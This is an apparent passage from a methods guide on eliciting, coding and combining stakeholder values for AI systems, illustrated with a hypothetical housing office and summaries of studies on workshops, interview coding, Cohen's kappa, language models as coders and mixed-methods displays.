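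Woudstra, Tummers and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices*, used focus groups, interviews and a survey to study the same new keyhole operation for bleeding in the brain. The 18 people in focus groups raised 34 themes, and the 17 interviewees raised 58. But the five focus groups took less than four hours in all, at 45 minutes each, while the 28 interviews took about 28 hours, so the groups produced far more themes per hour despite producing fewer per person. *Revealing barriers and facilitators to use a new genetic test* also found that interviews produced more items per person (1.9 against 0.9), but the totals were almost equal, at 29 for interviews and 30 for focus groups, and neither method found everything.

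Groups also produce agreement, perhaps sometimes too early. Woudstra and colleagues first put patients, medical staff and policy experts in separate groups and then mixed them. In the mixed groups, 18% of the coded contributions expressed agreement and another 8% expressed support, whereas nearly all contributions in the interviews were questions, answers or elaborations. Some of the agreement was probably genuine, but the mixed groups were also asked to bring their perspectives together, and participants may have been reluctant to disagree with a stroke patient on a short video call.

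Researchers can instead relay arguments between people who never meet, as Kuo and colleagues did with homeless participants and county workers. When Woudstra and colleagues did this in a second round of interviews, the share of themes that more than one kind of stakeholder addressed rose from 25% to 58%, compared with a rise from 16% to 35% in the focus groups. But the interviews took 315 hours of the researchers' time, while the focus groups took 95.

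People can dominate a group without talking too much. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and 4 academics judged 13 uses of AI. Some community representatives needed encouragement to speak because they felt they lacked technical knowledge. Many of the police knew about as little but spoke up anyway. The organisers reshuffled the groups at midday so that nobody stayed with the same people. The imbalance would be worse in a housing workshop, because the caseworker may handle the applicant's file the following week.

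A facilitator can also have people write down their views before anyone speaks, and keep those notes. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) advises facilitators to draw out several members of a group even if one person presents its decision, and to be comfortable leaving a disagreement unresolved. An unresolved disagreement is usually the better result for a value map. Rosa and Irena could both sign a statement that housing should be fair, and the office would learn nothing. In *PolicyPad* (2025), small groups of mental health experts wrote rules for a language model, and some disagreed about whether it should act like a therapist. A developer needs to know that before choosing a rule.

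### Ten values from three colleagues

In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) describe a method for turning a general discussion of values into limits on a system's behaviour. They tested it on Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The app combines a 12-item questionnaire with measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature to estimate the risk that the disease will suddenly get worse. Its advice ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a health professional immediately. The app fills doctors' surgeries if its advice is too cautious, and can leave a patient seriously ill at home if it is too relaxed.

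The researchers began with a focus group made up of a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients. They used the group's accounts to create two fictional patients and write three short scenarios about dilemmas the app might cause. All three scenarios concerned responsibility, the group's main worry.

Three colleagues from the researchers' own institute then tried out the scenarios in a two-hour pilot. For each scenario, the facilitator asked how the app should behave, why, and which circumstances mattered. Participants wrote their thoughts on sticky notes for five minutes before sharing them. They debated whether the app should send a smoker with worse symptoms to the doctor more often than a non-smoker who looks after himself but would like some company. One participant thought that smoking was private and that the app should not discriminate by lifestyle. Another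 replied that an app that ignored smoking would treat the symptoms but not the cause.

The researchers drew ten values from the session: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. The participants, who were colleagues standing in for patients, found it hard to name values, even with a list of common healthcare values. They mostly gave examples, which the facilitator put into value terms and checked with them where possible. The researchers categorised the rest later, so the ten names are partly their own.

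### From well-being to a five-point scale

A value such as well-being is too broad to determine when an app should send someone to a doctor. Ziegfeld and colleagues therefore broke three of the ten values (autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare) into "contributors", measurable factors that raise or lower how well a situation serves a value. Pain and stress, for example, are contributors to well-being. One contributor can affect another, as when pain disturbs sleep, or belong to two values, as social support does to well-being and autonomy. The researchers took the contributors from published literature because practitioners know what matters in their work but may not know the validated ways to measure it.

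They then held a 2.5-hour workshop with a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also had COPD. To keep the task manageable, they reduced the app's advice to three options, each with its own colour of poker chip. Green meant care at home without medication, yellow meant self-treatment with medication, and red meant contacting a health professional that day.

Each participant chose a top three from cards naming contributors, and the group then agreed on three. The group placed these along an arrow on a gameboard, with the most important at the top and gaps to show how much more one mattered than the next. Each contributor had a scale with five labelled levels. Participants put one or more chips on every level, using colours to show which advice would be acceptable there. The levels with a chip of a given colour form the acceptable range for that advice. The group then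 considered how contributors affected one another and whether exceptional circumstances would change the ranges.

The participants added shortness of breath on a blank card, explaining that pain is usually less relevant in COPD. They put it in their top three and used the urgency scale for it because it had no scale of its own. The prepared cards did not include this common symptom of the disease, which is a good reason to provide blank ones.

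The paper contradicts itself about the rest of the top three. It first lists the group's choices as shortness of breath, lifestyle and therapy adherence (how well patients follow their treatment). Later it states that the group left lifestyle out because it was too similar to adherence, but it doesn't name a replacement. The text doesn't show which version is right, so the ranking isn't reliable evidence of what matters in COPD care. The discrepancy also shows how easily a group decision can be misreported. A photograph of the board, which participants check before they leave, would prevent most such errors.

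### The most stringent advice prevails

The participants agreed on a rule for cases where contributors point to different advice: the contributor that calls for the most stringent advice prevails. If the three options are numbered 1 (home care), 2 (medication) and 3 (contact a professional), the rule is

advice = max(a₁(x₁), a₂(x₂), a₃(x₃))

where xᵢ is the patient's level on contributor *i* and aᵢ(xᵢ) is the advice that the group assigned to that level. Suppose the group had put mild shortness of breath under home care and poor adherence under contacting a professional. A patient with both gets a 1 and a 3, so the app tells him to contact a professional. The participants explained that they preferred to prevent illness and stay on the safe side.

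Participants had ranked the contributors on the arrow, using gaps to show how much more one mattered than another. The ranking decided which contributors got onto the board, but it did not affect the advice after that. The rule takes a maximum without weighting the contributors, so the lowest-ranked of the three can override the other two.

Adding contributors also can only make the advice stricter. If each one independently calls for a professional on 10% of days, at least one of three will do so on 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of days, and at least one of ten on 65%. One colleague in the pilot had objected to sending a patient to the doctor "for every cough", and each added contributor brings the rule closer to that.

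In other cases the rule is too lenient. Participants in an earlier trial of the gameboard thought that moderate pain usually calls for medication, but that it calls for a doctor if the patient isn't taking his medicine. If poor adherence alone didn't call for a doctor, the maximum would be 2, and the app would recommend medication even though the patient isn't taking it. The workshop therefore needs a separate step on how contributors interact.

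The group also jointly refused to let the app consider a shortage of healthcare staff in its advice, because a shortage should not restrict the care a patient gets. This limit seems to conflict with "pressure on healthcare", one of the three values the researchers had brought to the session. It also depends on the assumption that staff and medicine shortages are uncommon, which participants said was true of COPD care, though one added that cancer would be different. Ziegfeld and colleagues recommend recording such assumptions, since the participants' answers might change if shortages arose. A value map should include the assumption in the same entry as the refusal.

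The housing office could not simply copy the rule, because a home given to one applicant is unavailable to the others, whereas telling one patient to see a doctor rarely stops another from seeing one. Suppose there are three danger criteria, such as damp, overcrowding or a violent household, and each of 1,000 applicants has an independent 10% chance of meeting each one. About 271 applicants would meet at least one and go to the top of the list. If the office had 40 vacant flats, it would still have to choose among the 271, and the stakeholders disagree about how to do that. Chips would suit actions that the office can offer to everyone who qualifies, such as an inspection or a call from a caseworker within a day.

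### What six people can show

The pilot and the gameboard session, with six participants in total, showed that people can finish the tasks in the time allowed and that a group can turn a vague value into thresholds a programmer could test. They also showed that a list from the literature can omit something practitioners consider obvious. Ziegfeld and colleagues present the results only as illustrations of the method and call for tests with more representative participants.

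Six people can't show where the thresholds should be. Only one is described as a patient, and that person was also a doctor. If one in five stakeholders held some objection, about half of random groups of three would include nobody who held it (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The workshop groups weren't random, because the researchers recruited from their own institute and networks.

No second group of stakeholders repeated the finished session either, so nobody knows whether it would have placed the chips differently. The police workshop suggests that it might have. Groups there marked each use of AI as green (low risk), amber (medium risk, with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy). Of the five groups that rated AI for transcribing or translating calls and statements, one chose green, three chose amber and one chose red. The green group concentrated on legal compliance, data security and training. The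 red group feared that the software would misunderstand victims and witnesses, with worse effects for Black people. If the organisers had run only one of these two groups, they could have reported its rating as the stakeholders' limit.

Some limits were more stable across groups. All four groups that rated software for predicting who will reoffend marked it red. They objected to the idea itself, whereas most other objections concerned how the police would use a tool. The participants came largely through the networks of a police programme against racial bias, so the wider public might judge differently. Still, agreement among four groups is better evidence than the verdict of one, so the housing office would learn more from three short workshops with different people than from a single long workshop.

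### Keeping a diary of what goes wrong

*Co-Constructing Alignment*, by Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), starts from systems people already use. Its 12 participants were researchers in fields from machine learning to the humanities who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks before the workshop, they kept a "misalignment diary" of moments when a response didn't fit the situation. They noted what they wanted, where the response went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended.

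They then met in four groups of three for about three hours, each bringing two diary entries. The groups first discussed what had happened, then why it mattered and which value was at stake, without a list of values to choose from. Each group picked one kind of misalignment and described its opposite as the goal. To get away from the usual chat window, participants chose pictures as metaphors for how they wanted to deal with the model. One compared it to herding goats, which are less obedient than sheep. Participants annotated the pictures with verbs such as "guiding" or "questioning" and finally designed controls.

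Most of the problems participants reported were mundane. Models invented authors and sources, or described code fixes as "bulletproofs" when they didn't work. A request for publications on movements against slavery returned mostly American material. A model advised one participant, who was planning a study, to involve people in the middle of mental health crises. The groups used such cases to identify values like research integrity, reliability and nuance, along with broader ones such as sustainability and human care. A few participants also reported interactions that had gone well.

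| What users wanted to do | Features they proposed |
|---|---|
| Adjust the output | Sliders for trade-offs between values; filters for date, language or discipline |
| Understand the model's standpoint | A world map showing where the material behind an answer comes from |
| Decide when not to use it | A daily usage limit; a guide to when the model is likely to help |
| Act together with other users | A shared library of good prompts |

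The workshop asked people to invent controls, so it can't show how many users want them. One participant had no interest in learning tricks for writing better prompts. Arzberger and colleagues report that many participants found it hard to turn values into features. They also warn that these controls could burden users with fixing systems they didn't build. The participants came from personal academic networks, and nobody built or tested their proposals.

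A slider also raises a problem in the housing office that the study didn't face, because the study's users were mostly adjusting answers to their own questions. If each caseworker using the system could set the balance between danger and waiting time, Rosa's place on the list would depend on who was on duty. Giving direct stakeholders control can take away the predictability that indirect stakeholders like Rosa had asked for.

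### Values before a system exists and values in use

Participants in the COPD workshops started with general words and needed a second session to make them specific, while the diaries started with specific incidents. The two projects differed in when they asked people about the system, but also in their participants, systems and use of a value list, so timing may not explain the difference. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same system before and after they used it, which neither project did.

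Diaries are biased toward what goes wrong, so a value that the system already respects may never appear in them. If the housing software kept medical files secure, the caseworkers would not mention privacy in their notes, and someone reading only the diaries might conclude that nobody cared about it. Diaries also come only from people who see the system's output, so they leave out an applicant ranked too low, who sees only that no offer arrives.

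Early workshops can also suggest a different purpose for a system. Participants who objected to predictions of reoffending proposed asking instead what would help a person not to reoffend. People can also check a running system against limits set early. Most groups in the workshop accepted live facial recognition, but only for serious crimes and with safeguards against racial bias. Jorgensen and colleagues report that Essex Police paused its use of the technology in March 2026, after the workshop, because a study had found that it performed significantly differently for Black people.

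The housing office could get both kinds of evidence by running the software for two weeks alongside the current procedure, without letting it affect any offer. Caseworkers would note each ranking that seemed wrong and why. Rosa and other applicants could review a few anonymised cases in which the software and the caseworker disagreed. The office would then show these cases to the people who set the limits and ask whether they would still put the chips in the same places.

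## Coding transcripts as values

Interviews and workshops produce hundreds of pages of transcripts for the housing office. To find every applicant who mentioned a broken promise, someone has to read them and label the passages, which researchers call coding. In thematic analysis, a common method for analyzing interviews, researchers then group these labels, or codes, into broader themes and check each theme against the transcripts.

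Coders start by cutting the transcript into passages that each make one point. Very short passages lose their meaning. Rosa's "Then fine, I'd have known" makes no sense without the question she was answering, so coders should keep the question with it. In very long passages, several values end up under one code, and nobody can tell which words it is based on.

### One sentence coded two ways

Suppose Irena tells an interviewer, "I know some people live in worse places, but my mum can't manage her stairs any more, and I've paid rent here for eleven years, so why should the flat below me go to a stranger?" Coders can label this statement using a fixed list, such as the moral foundations, or build their codes from what people say.

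| Irena's words | Fixed list | Codes built from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Some people live in worse places | Care | Admits that others need it more |
| My mum can't manage her stairs | Care | Living near a parent who needs help |
| I've paid rent here for eleven years | Proportionality | Credit for reliable tenants |
| Why should it go to a stranger? | Loyalty | Wary of unknown neighbours |

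With the fixed list, Irena's concern for her mother and her concession to people in worse homes are both coded as "care". The concern of the mother whose son is ill from mould would get the same code, although she and Irena want opposite rules. Counting "care" codes would therefore make two people competing for one flat appear to agree. Coding from the list also leaves out the stairs and the eleven years, which a designer would need to know about.

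The codes built from the interviews keep those details but are hard to compare with another city's results or with Irena's questionnaire scores. They also depend more on who does the coding, since another coder might read the last phrase as a complaint that nobody had consulted the tenants. The office can build its own codes first and then file each one under a foundation if one fits. Rosa's wish to be able to plan doesn't clearly fit any of the six, so the office should leave it unfiled.

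### Writing the codebook

A codebook tells coders what each code means and when to use it. Rosa's value might have this entry:

| Part of the entry | Being able to plan |
|---|---|
| Definition | The speaker wants to know in advance how the office will decide |
| Use it when | She mentions a promise, a change of rules or a plan that depended on them |
| Don't use it when | She says only that the wait is too long (use "short wait") |
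| Borderline case | "I've waited nine years and nobody tells me anything." Use both codes, because she wants information as well as a home |

Coders spend most of their effort on borderline cases. They try the draft codebook on a few transcripts and add a rule for each passage that the existing rules don't settle. They then have to recode the earlier transcripts so that the same words get the same code regardless of when someone read them.

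Two people should code the transcripts independently before comparing results. *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (Van der Veek, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a typical disagreement. One coder had listed transparency as a separate value in a conversation about public safety. The other argued that the participant had said too little about transparency and had been talking about privacy. The first coder conceded, and transparency became part of privacy.

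That may have been the right reading, but anyone who sees only the final codes will think transparency never came up. The housing office should keep both original codings and the reason for each change. If the coders still disagree after talking it through, the map can show both readings, or the interviewer can ask the speaker what they meant.

### Cohen's kappa

Two coders who guessed would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

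κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 passages expresses a wish for a short wait.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 40 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 40 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 passages, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each says yes to half the passages. If they did so at random, they would both say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of passages and both say no to another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. By a widely used convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and above 0.80 as almost perfect.

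The same 80% agreement can produce a much lower kappa if the code is rare. Suppose both coders find a fear of violence in 5 passages, neither finds it in 75, and each alone finds it in another 10. Each coder has then applied the code to 15 passages, so chance agreement is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745 and kappa is only 0.22. Most of their agreement is on passages where neither found the fear, and they often disagree about which passages express it. The office should report kappa separately for each code, along with the counts, and calculate it from the coding done before any discussion.

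### Why agreement doesn't make a code right

Both coders might label Rosa's "Because you told us it was a queue" as support for ranking by years waited. If they do this every time, kappa is 1, but the map is still wrong, as Rosa told the interviewer. Coders who train together on the same codebook are likely to make the same mistakes.

Agreement and accuracy can differ greatly in large collections of text that people have coded for moral foundations. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) used three such collections: 33,686 tweets, 17,885 Reddit comments, and 54,867 passages from news articles. Trained coders had labelled the tweets and comments, and 654 crowdworkers had labelled the news passages. The paper analysed all three using the older set of five foundations and called purity "sanctity".

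Agreement was much better among the trained coders. On a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 0.5, the score for care was 0.71 on Twitter, which means two coders gave the same answer about 86% of the time, and 0.33 in the news, which means about 67%. The highest score was 0.83, for sanctity on Reddit. But Skorski and Landowska estimated the true labels with a statistical model that gives reliable annotators more weight, and by those estimates the Reddit coders missed 55% of the comments that expressed sanctity. Coders can agree this often and still miss so many if sanctity is rare, because most of their agreement is then on comments where it is absent.

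Even those "true" labels are estimated from the coders' own answers, so they can't reveal a mistake that every coder made. The office needs people outside the coding team to find such mistakes. It could show some coded passages to the people who said them, or ask an applicant on the waiting list to code a sample.

### Axies: building a list for one context

A team with 60,000 written comments can't read them all before deciding on its codes. Liscio and colleagues designed Axies for this situation. Annotators decide what the values are, using software that selects the next comment for each of them to read. Liscio and colleagues used this method to produce the lists of values for Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy that they compared with Schwartz's general list.

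A language model turns each comment into a string of 768 numbers, so that comments with similar meanings lie close together. The software then picks

next comment = the *o* with the largest value of min d(*o*, *s*)

where d is the distance between two texts, and *s* runs over the comments that the group has already seen and the values that this annotator has already written down. In other words, it looks for the comment least like anything so far. The annotator reads it, names any new value behind it and adds keywords. She stops when a run of new comments has left her list unchanged.

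The three annotators in a group then merge their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values, which they combine, reword or leave alone before moving to the next pair. Finally, for each value, they write down what a person who holds it is trying to achieve. In the test, Liscio and colleagues found that annotators took a little over an hour on average to explore a topic alone and each group took almost two hours to merge its lists, so each merged list took about nine person-hours.

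The lists were more specific to their topics than Schwartz's list, though some of their values were not. Two policy experts rated how useful each value would be to someone making policy on a topic, and found "control", from a Covid list, more useful for energy than for Covid. Crowdworkers found the energy values less clear than Schwartz's. They were puzzled by "distrust", which the annotators had defined as the view that governments and big companies shouldn't solve citizens' problems for them.

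The crowdworkers who coded 100 comments on each topic agreed with each other more often when they used the new lists. Agreement was poor on average for Schwartz's values. It was no better than fair for many of the new values, though it was substantial for a few.

The claim that the lists don't depend on who makes them rests on a lenient test. Liscio and colleagues counted two values as associated if the crowdworkers had applied both to at least one of the same comments. Every value was associated with at least one value in the other group's list, but one shared comment is weak evidence that two values mean the same thing. One group's Covid list included "nuclear family" and the other's included "acceptance of misbehavior". All six annotators were also highly educated, aged between 20 and 35, and living in the Netherlands.

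Nobody has yet compared Axies with the same procedure without the software, so the software's contribution is unknown. With thirty interviews, the housing office could read them all. The software would be more useful if thousands of applicants had written comments in a survey, but the office couldn't use the selected comments to estimate how common a value is, because the software is designed to pick unusual ones.

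### Language models as coders

Coding is slow, and a second coder doubles the cost, so researchers have tried using language models. Van der Veek tested three small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Running them locally matters for housing interviews, which may cover illness or a violent partner and which the office shouldn't send to an outside company. Two human coders looked for eight values in each of 20 conversations in which a chatbot had asked people to reflect on their values in decisions about public safety. The coders settled their differences, and the models then did the same task.

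| Task | Two humans, before discussion | Models against the settled human codes | Models against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which values occur | 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Ranking the values | 0.82 | 0.54 to 0.57 | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| Rating their importance | 0.86 | 0.47 to 0.51 | 0.59 to 0.70 |

The figures are kappas, and those for ranking and importance give partial credit for near misses and exclude values that both sides marked as absent. The models were good at finding values but much less reliable at judging which mattered most.

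The thesis's headline result is a kappa of at least 0.808 for finding values, which also leaves out values that both sides marked as absent. This figure is hard to interpret. If *a* is the number of values that both sides found, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one side found, then after this trimming

observed agreement − chance agreement = −2*bc* / (*a* + *b* + *c*)²

This can't be above zero, so ordinary kappa can't be either. The thesis's 0.808 must have been calculated in some other way. The figures in the table, which use all the values, are safer to rely on.

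The thesis is a promising first test, but it is student work on 20 conversations and not a basis for policy. The task was also fairly easy, because participants often named their values outright and the models' instructions defined the four values the chatbot was working with. Both human coders were computer scientists with no special expertise in values.

Tests with larger models on other material gave similar results. Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had two OpenAI models code transcripts in physics education. After the researchers tuned the instructions, kappa was above 0.6 for three themes and moderate for a fourth. The models had more trouble with ideas not specific to physics, so they may also have trouble with codes like "fairness". *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models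 for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) reports substantial agreement between ChatGPT and human coders on a complex fixed scheme, after the researchers broke the task into steps.

Skorski and Landowska found that three large language models missed 19% of moral passages on average, compared with 53% for human annotators, but wrongly flagged 16% of the other passages, compared with 10% for the annotators. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages express care. At these rates, a model would find 81 of them and wrongly flag 145 others, while a typical annotator would find 47 and wrongly flag 91. In both cases, nearly two-thirds of the flagged passages would be wrong, so a person would have to read them, but the office would miss fewer passages that express care if it used the model.

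Some of the labels that only the models applied are debatable. One Reddit comment urged the owner of a stolen cat to report the theft to the police. No annotator had seen anything moral in it, but a model labelled it with care, fairness and authority, the last because it appealed to the police. Someone can want a stolen cat returned without caring much about authority. Still, an expert who reviewed a selection of such cases agreed with the models' labels in most of them.

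In the Delft thesis, the models agreed with one another more than with people, so if the office used two models as its two coders, a high kappa between them could just reflect shared habits. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had pairs of model coders label texts from education, law, sociology and medicine and then debate their disagreements. Coding was more accurate when the debates were intense and stayed unresolved, so quick agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy. Unlike human coders, the models also rarely asked questions to clear up an uncertainty.

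Shorter codebooks also improved accuracy. But Kim and Mitchell cite earlier work in which rules from debates over borderline cases helped, and such rules make a codebook longer. The office could try giving a model a few codes at a time, each with its full rules.

### What automatic coding tends to miss

People rarely name their values. For a Delft master's thesis, *Uncovering Value Dynamics in Conversations Using Computational Methods*, Chopra (2025) observed three workshops with three or four students each. Participants told stories or used phrases like "a circle of death" for a team that worked badly. Some never found a word for what they cared about, even with a list in front of them.

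Chopra also built a tool that compares each spoken sentence with eight example sentences for each of 108 values. In one sentence of a made-up conversation, a team member cares less about the numbers than about whether people trust a new product. The list had no entry for trust, and the tool's top matches were safety, competitive advantage and daring. The scores ranged only from 0.22 for the top value to 0.18 for the tenth. Chopra did not formally validate the tool. A large language model would probably do better on that sentence, but other problems come from the coding scheme or the transcript.

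Coding each value as only yes or no loses the speaker's hedging. Some students introduced a value with "I'm not sure, but I guess" and seemed to still be working out what they thought. If a coder writes "fairness: yes" for one of them, that student looks as certain as someone who would walk out over fairness. Kim and Mitchell let their model coders answer "undecidable", which records the coder's doubt but not the speaker's. The housing office could add a column for how firmly each person spoke.

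When participants don't mention a value, there is no passage to code. At a leadership conference where Chopra tried an early version of the tool, participants had ranked social values among their top priorities in a survey, but the tool found far fewer social values in the discussions. People may have kept quiet about these values, or the topics may not have called for them. The tool may also have missed them, since it covered only 20 values. Similarly, an applicant who never criticises her caseworker may be content or afraid. It helps to mark long pauses in the transcript and to separate "asked but said nothing" from "not asked" on the coding sheet.

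Irony can reverse the meaning of a statement and therefore how it should be coded. If a caseworker says, "Great, a computer that knows my families better than I do," a model may well recognize the irony. But if she says only "That'll be a big help" in a flat voice, her words read as praise in the transcript, and a human coder would misread them just as a model would. The interviewer should therefore note the tone during the interview.

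Coders can easily mistake one speaker's conflicting values for two separate opinions. One of the students stressed efficiency and accountability when playing a team leader, then well-being and inclusion when speaking as a colleague. In Rosa's interview, a tally would show one passage in favour of the queue and one in favour of the sick child, which would make her seem undecided even though she had said exactly when each should win. Her coder should link the two passages and note that the child had ended up in hospital by the second.

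## Combining survey results with what people say

Once the coders finish, the housing office has two kinds of evidence about the same people. Irena scored 4.50 for proportionality on the questionnaire, while in her interview she talked about her mother's stairs and eleven years of rent. A mixed-methods design is a plan for collecting and combining numbers and words. The office should write the plan before the results come in, because afterwards it will be tempting to quote only the interviews that match the charts.

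### Which to do first

The quickest plan is a convergent design, in which researchers run the survey and the interviews over the same period, analyse them separately and then compare the results. *Healthcare professionals’ conceptualizations of palliative care and readiness for early integration* combined ratings and written answers in one survey. Finnish health professionals rated statements about palliative care, which relieves the suffering of seriously ill people, and also defined it in their own words. If most people give high ratings, the ratings can hide differences in what they have in mind, so the researchers compared the definitions with 25 components taken from guidelines. The housing office could likewise print "What would a fair ranking look like?" below the fairness items. If an interview in a convergent design raises something new, it is too late to add it to the survey.

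The office could instead run the survey first and use the answers to decide whom to interview and what to ask. *Implementing traumatic brain injury screening in behavioral health treatment settings* describes a project that did both. In the housing case, the office might invite applicants with high care scores who also want to rank people by years waited. Someone would then need to know who gave which answers, but anonymity helps applicants answer candidly. An outside body could hold the names and send the invitations.

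Running a survey before the interviews doesn't by itself provide this advantage. In *Privacy Ethics Alignment in AI* (2025), respondents who wanted to say more left an email address, and the researchers held 12 interviews and two focus groups with volunteers. People with spare time or strong feelings are more likely to volunteer, whatever their scores.

The third option is to interview people first and write the survey from what they say. No ready-made questionnaire would include Rosa's claim that new rules should apply only to new people, but after her interview the office could ask 400 applicants whether they agree with it. This option takes longest, and the survey will miss whatever the interviewees didn't mention unless it also includes an open question. It still suits the housing office best, because the moral foundations questionnaire has no item about waiting for a home.

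### A joint display for the housing office

A joint display is a table that sets survey results and interview findings on the same topic side by side. According to *Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods*, it also includes an interpretation of what the two mean together. *The Iterative Convergent Design for Mobile Health Usability Testing* notes that a joint display is easier to build if the survey and interviews asked matching questions.

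Suppose 60 applicants who have waited more than five years fill in the MFQ-2, and 12 of them also give interviews.

| Matter | Survey (60 people) | Interviews (12 of the 60) | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Average 4.4 out of 5 | 9 want to rank by years waited, 2 put danger first, 1 is undecided | Discordance: the two seem to conflict |
| Proportionality | Average 3.9 | 7 say that people earn a home by waiting | Confirmation: both lead to the same conclusion |
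| Loyalty | Average 3.1 | 4 mention relatives nearby, nobody mentions the country | Expansion: the interviews add detail |
| Being able to plan | Not measured | 6 made plans that depended on the queue | Complementarity: only the interviews cover it |

Most studies use the first three labels, and *Longitudinal changes in motivational determinants of sustainable diets* adds complementarity. The office should define each label in advance. *Identifying meaningful subpopulation segments among older public assistance recipients*, a Japanese study, asked interviewees whether they could think of anyone who fitted each group in its analysis. It recorded concordance if all could, partial concordance if some could, and discordance if none could. The rule is clear, but "some" could mean anywhere from one to 11 people out of 12, so the housing display also gives the counts.

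The care row compares survey scores from 60 people with interviews with 12 of them. If the nine who argued from waiting time had an average care score of only 3.6, there would be little to explain, so the office should look up the interviewees' own scores. *Formative evaluation prior to implementation of a brief treatment* compared high or low survey answers with positive or negative views in interviews. For the housing study, the office could similarly sort interviewees by whether their care score was high or low and whether they argued from danger or from waiting time. Suppose eight of the nine have high care scores, so their focus on waiting time still needs explaining.

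### Why high care scores and waiting time can go together

The office can ask the eight people directly.

| Possible explanation | Follow-up question | An answer that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | "How did you choose your answers about compassion?" | "I ticked the top box all the way down." |
| A different meaning | "Who were you thinking of when you answered?" | "People stuck in one room for nine years." |
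| A role-bound view | "If you had a home and were writing the rule for another city, who would go first?" | "The sick child, I suppose." |
| A change of mind | "Would you have said the same on the day you filled in the form?" | "No, that was before I read about the new rules." |

Random error is unlikely to explain the group's average, which should be accurate to about 0.2 either way with 60 people. A wish to look kind could still raise everyone's score, and averaging wouldn't remove that bias. If people admit to ticking boxes without reading, the office should give their scores less weight and keep what they said in the interview.

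If the applicants were thinking of long waits, their survey answers don't conflict with what they said. They care about suffering and think waiting causes it, so the office should change the label from discordance to expansion. The results seemed to conflict only on the assumption that a caring person must put danger first, and the general care items never mentioned danger.

A role-bound view is one that a person holds because of her position. An applicant for housing may believe that sick children should generally come first and still argue for the rule that would get her a home. Both statements can be sincere, and she is entitled to make her own case. The map should show her claim alongside her role, and shouldn't replace it with the more generous answer she gave about a city where she had nothing at stake.

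To detect a change of mind, the office needs to know what people heard between the survey and the interview. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 people in Russia answer moral dilemmas. Most were in one of three groups that heard unpopular answers, either from six actors on a video call, from what seemed to be an AI system but was really a set of recordings, or from the same "AI" with a sentence or two of moral reasoning added. The "AI" influenced people more when it gave reasoning, and about as much as the actors did. The experiment compared different people under each condition, so it doesn't show how long such an influence lasts. Still, the office has reason to note whether an applicant has been to a workshop or talked to a chatbot since filling in the form.

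More than one explanation may apply to the same person, so the interviewer should start by asking how that person chose their answers, because that question doesn't suggest any particular explanation.

### Estimating priorities from choices and reasons

Interviewing every respondent in a survey of a thousand people is rarely practical. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for estimating each person's priorities from the options they choose and the reasons they write down, and for deciding whom to ask again if the two conflict.

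The data came from Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that wanted residents' help with its energy policy. In consultation with 45 residents, it drew up six options, such as taking the lead itself or letting residents organise things themselves. In April and May 2020, 1,376 people divided 100 points among the options, and 876 of them explained at least one choice, giving 3,229 written reasons. Four annotators found 18 values in these reasons, and the researchers used the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

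The method starts with a table that links values to options, with a 1 if the value is relevant to the option and a 0 if it isn't. Everyone begins with the same table. In the Dutch data, a link got a 1 if at least 20 of all the reasons given for an option mentioned the value. A person's score for each value is then

score of a value = Σ (link between the value and an option × points for that option)

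Suppose Rosa divides 100 points among three housing proposals. She gives 60 to ranking applicants by years waited, 30 to refilling empty flats faster and 10 to putting people in danger first. She writes a reason only for the first: "I planned my life around the queue."

| Value | Years waited (60) | Refill flats faster (30) | Danger first (10) | Score from choices | Score after her reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
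| Short wait | 1, then 0 | 1 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Being able to plan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Based on her choices alone, a short wait ranks first. But when she explains why she chose ranking by years waited, she mentions being able to plan, not a short wait. The method treats this as a conflict and sets the link between that option and a short wait to 0, on the assumption that a short wait wasn't why she chose it. Being able to plan then ranks first and a short wait last.

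Liscio and colleagues call this rule MC and compare it with four others:

| Rule | How it estimates the ranking |
|---|---|
| C | Uses the choices alone |
| M | Counts how often the person's reasons mention each value |
| TB | Starts from the choices and breaks a tie in favour of a value that the reasons mention |
| MC | Removes the link between an option and any higher-ranked value missing from the reason for it |
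| MO | Compares the reasons for different options and removes links that they contradict |

Suppose someone supports the first option because they value leadership and the second because they value self-determination, and the starting table links both values to both options. MO removes self-determination from the first option and leadership from the second. The researchers also tested a combined method that applies MO, then MC, then TB.

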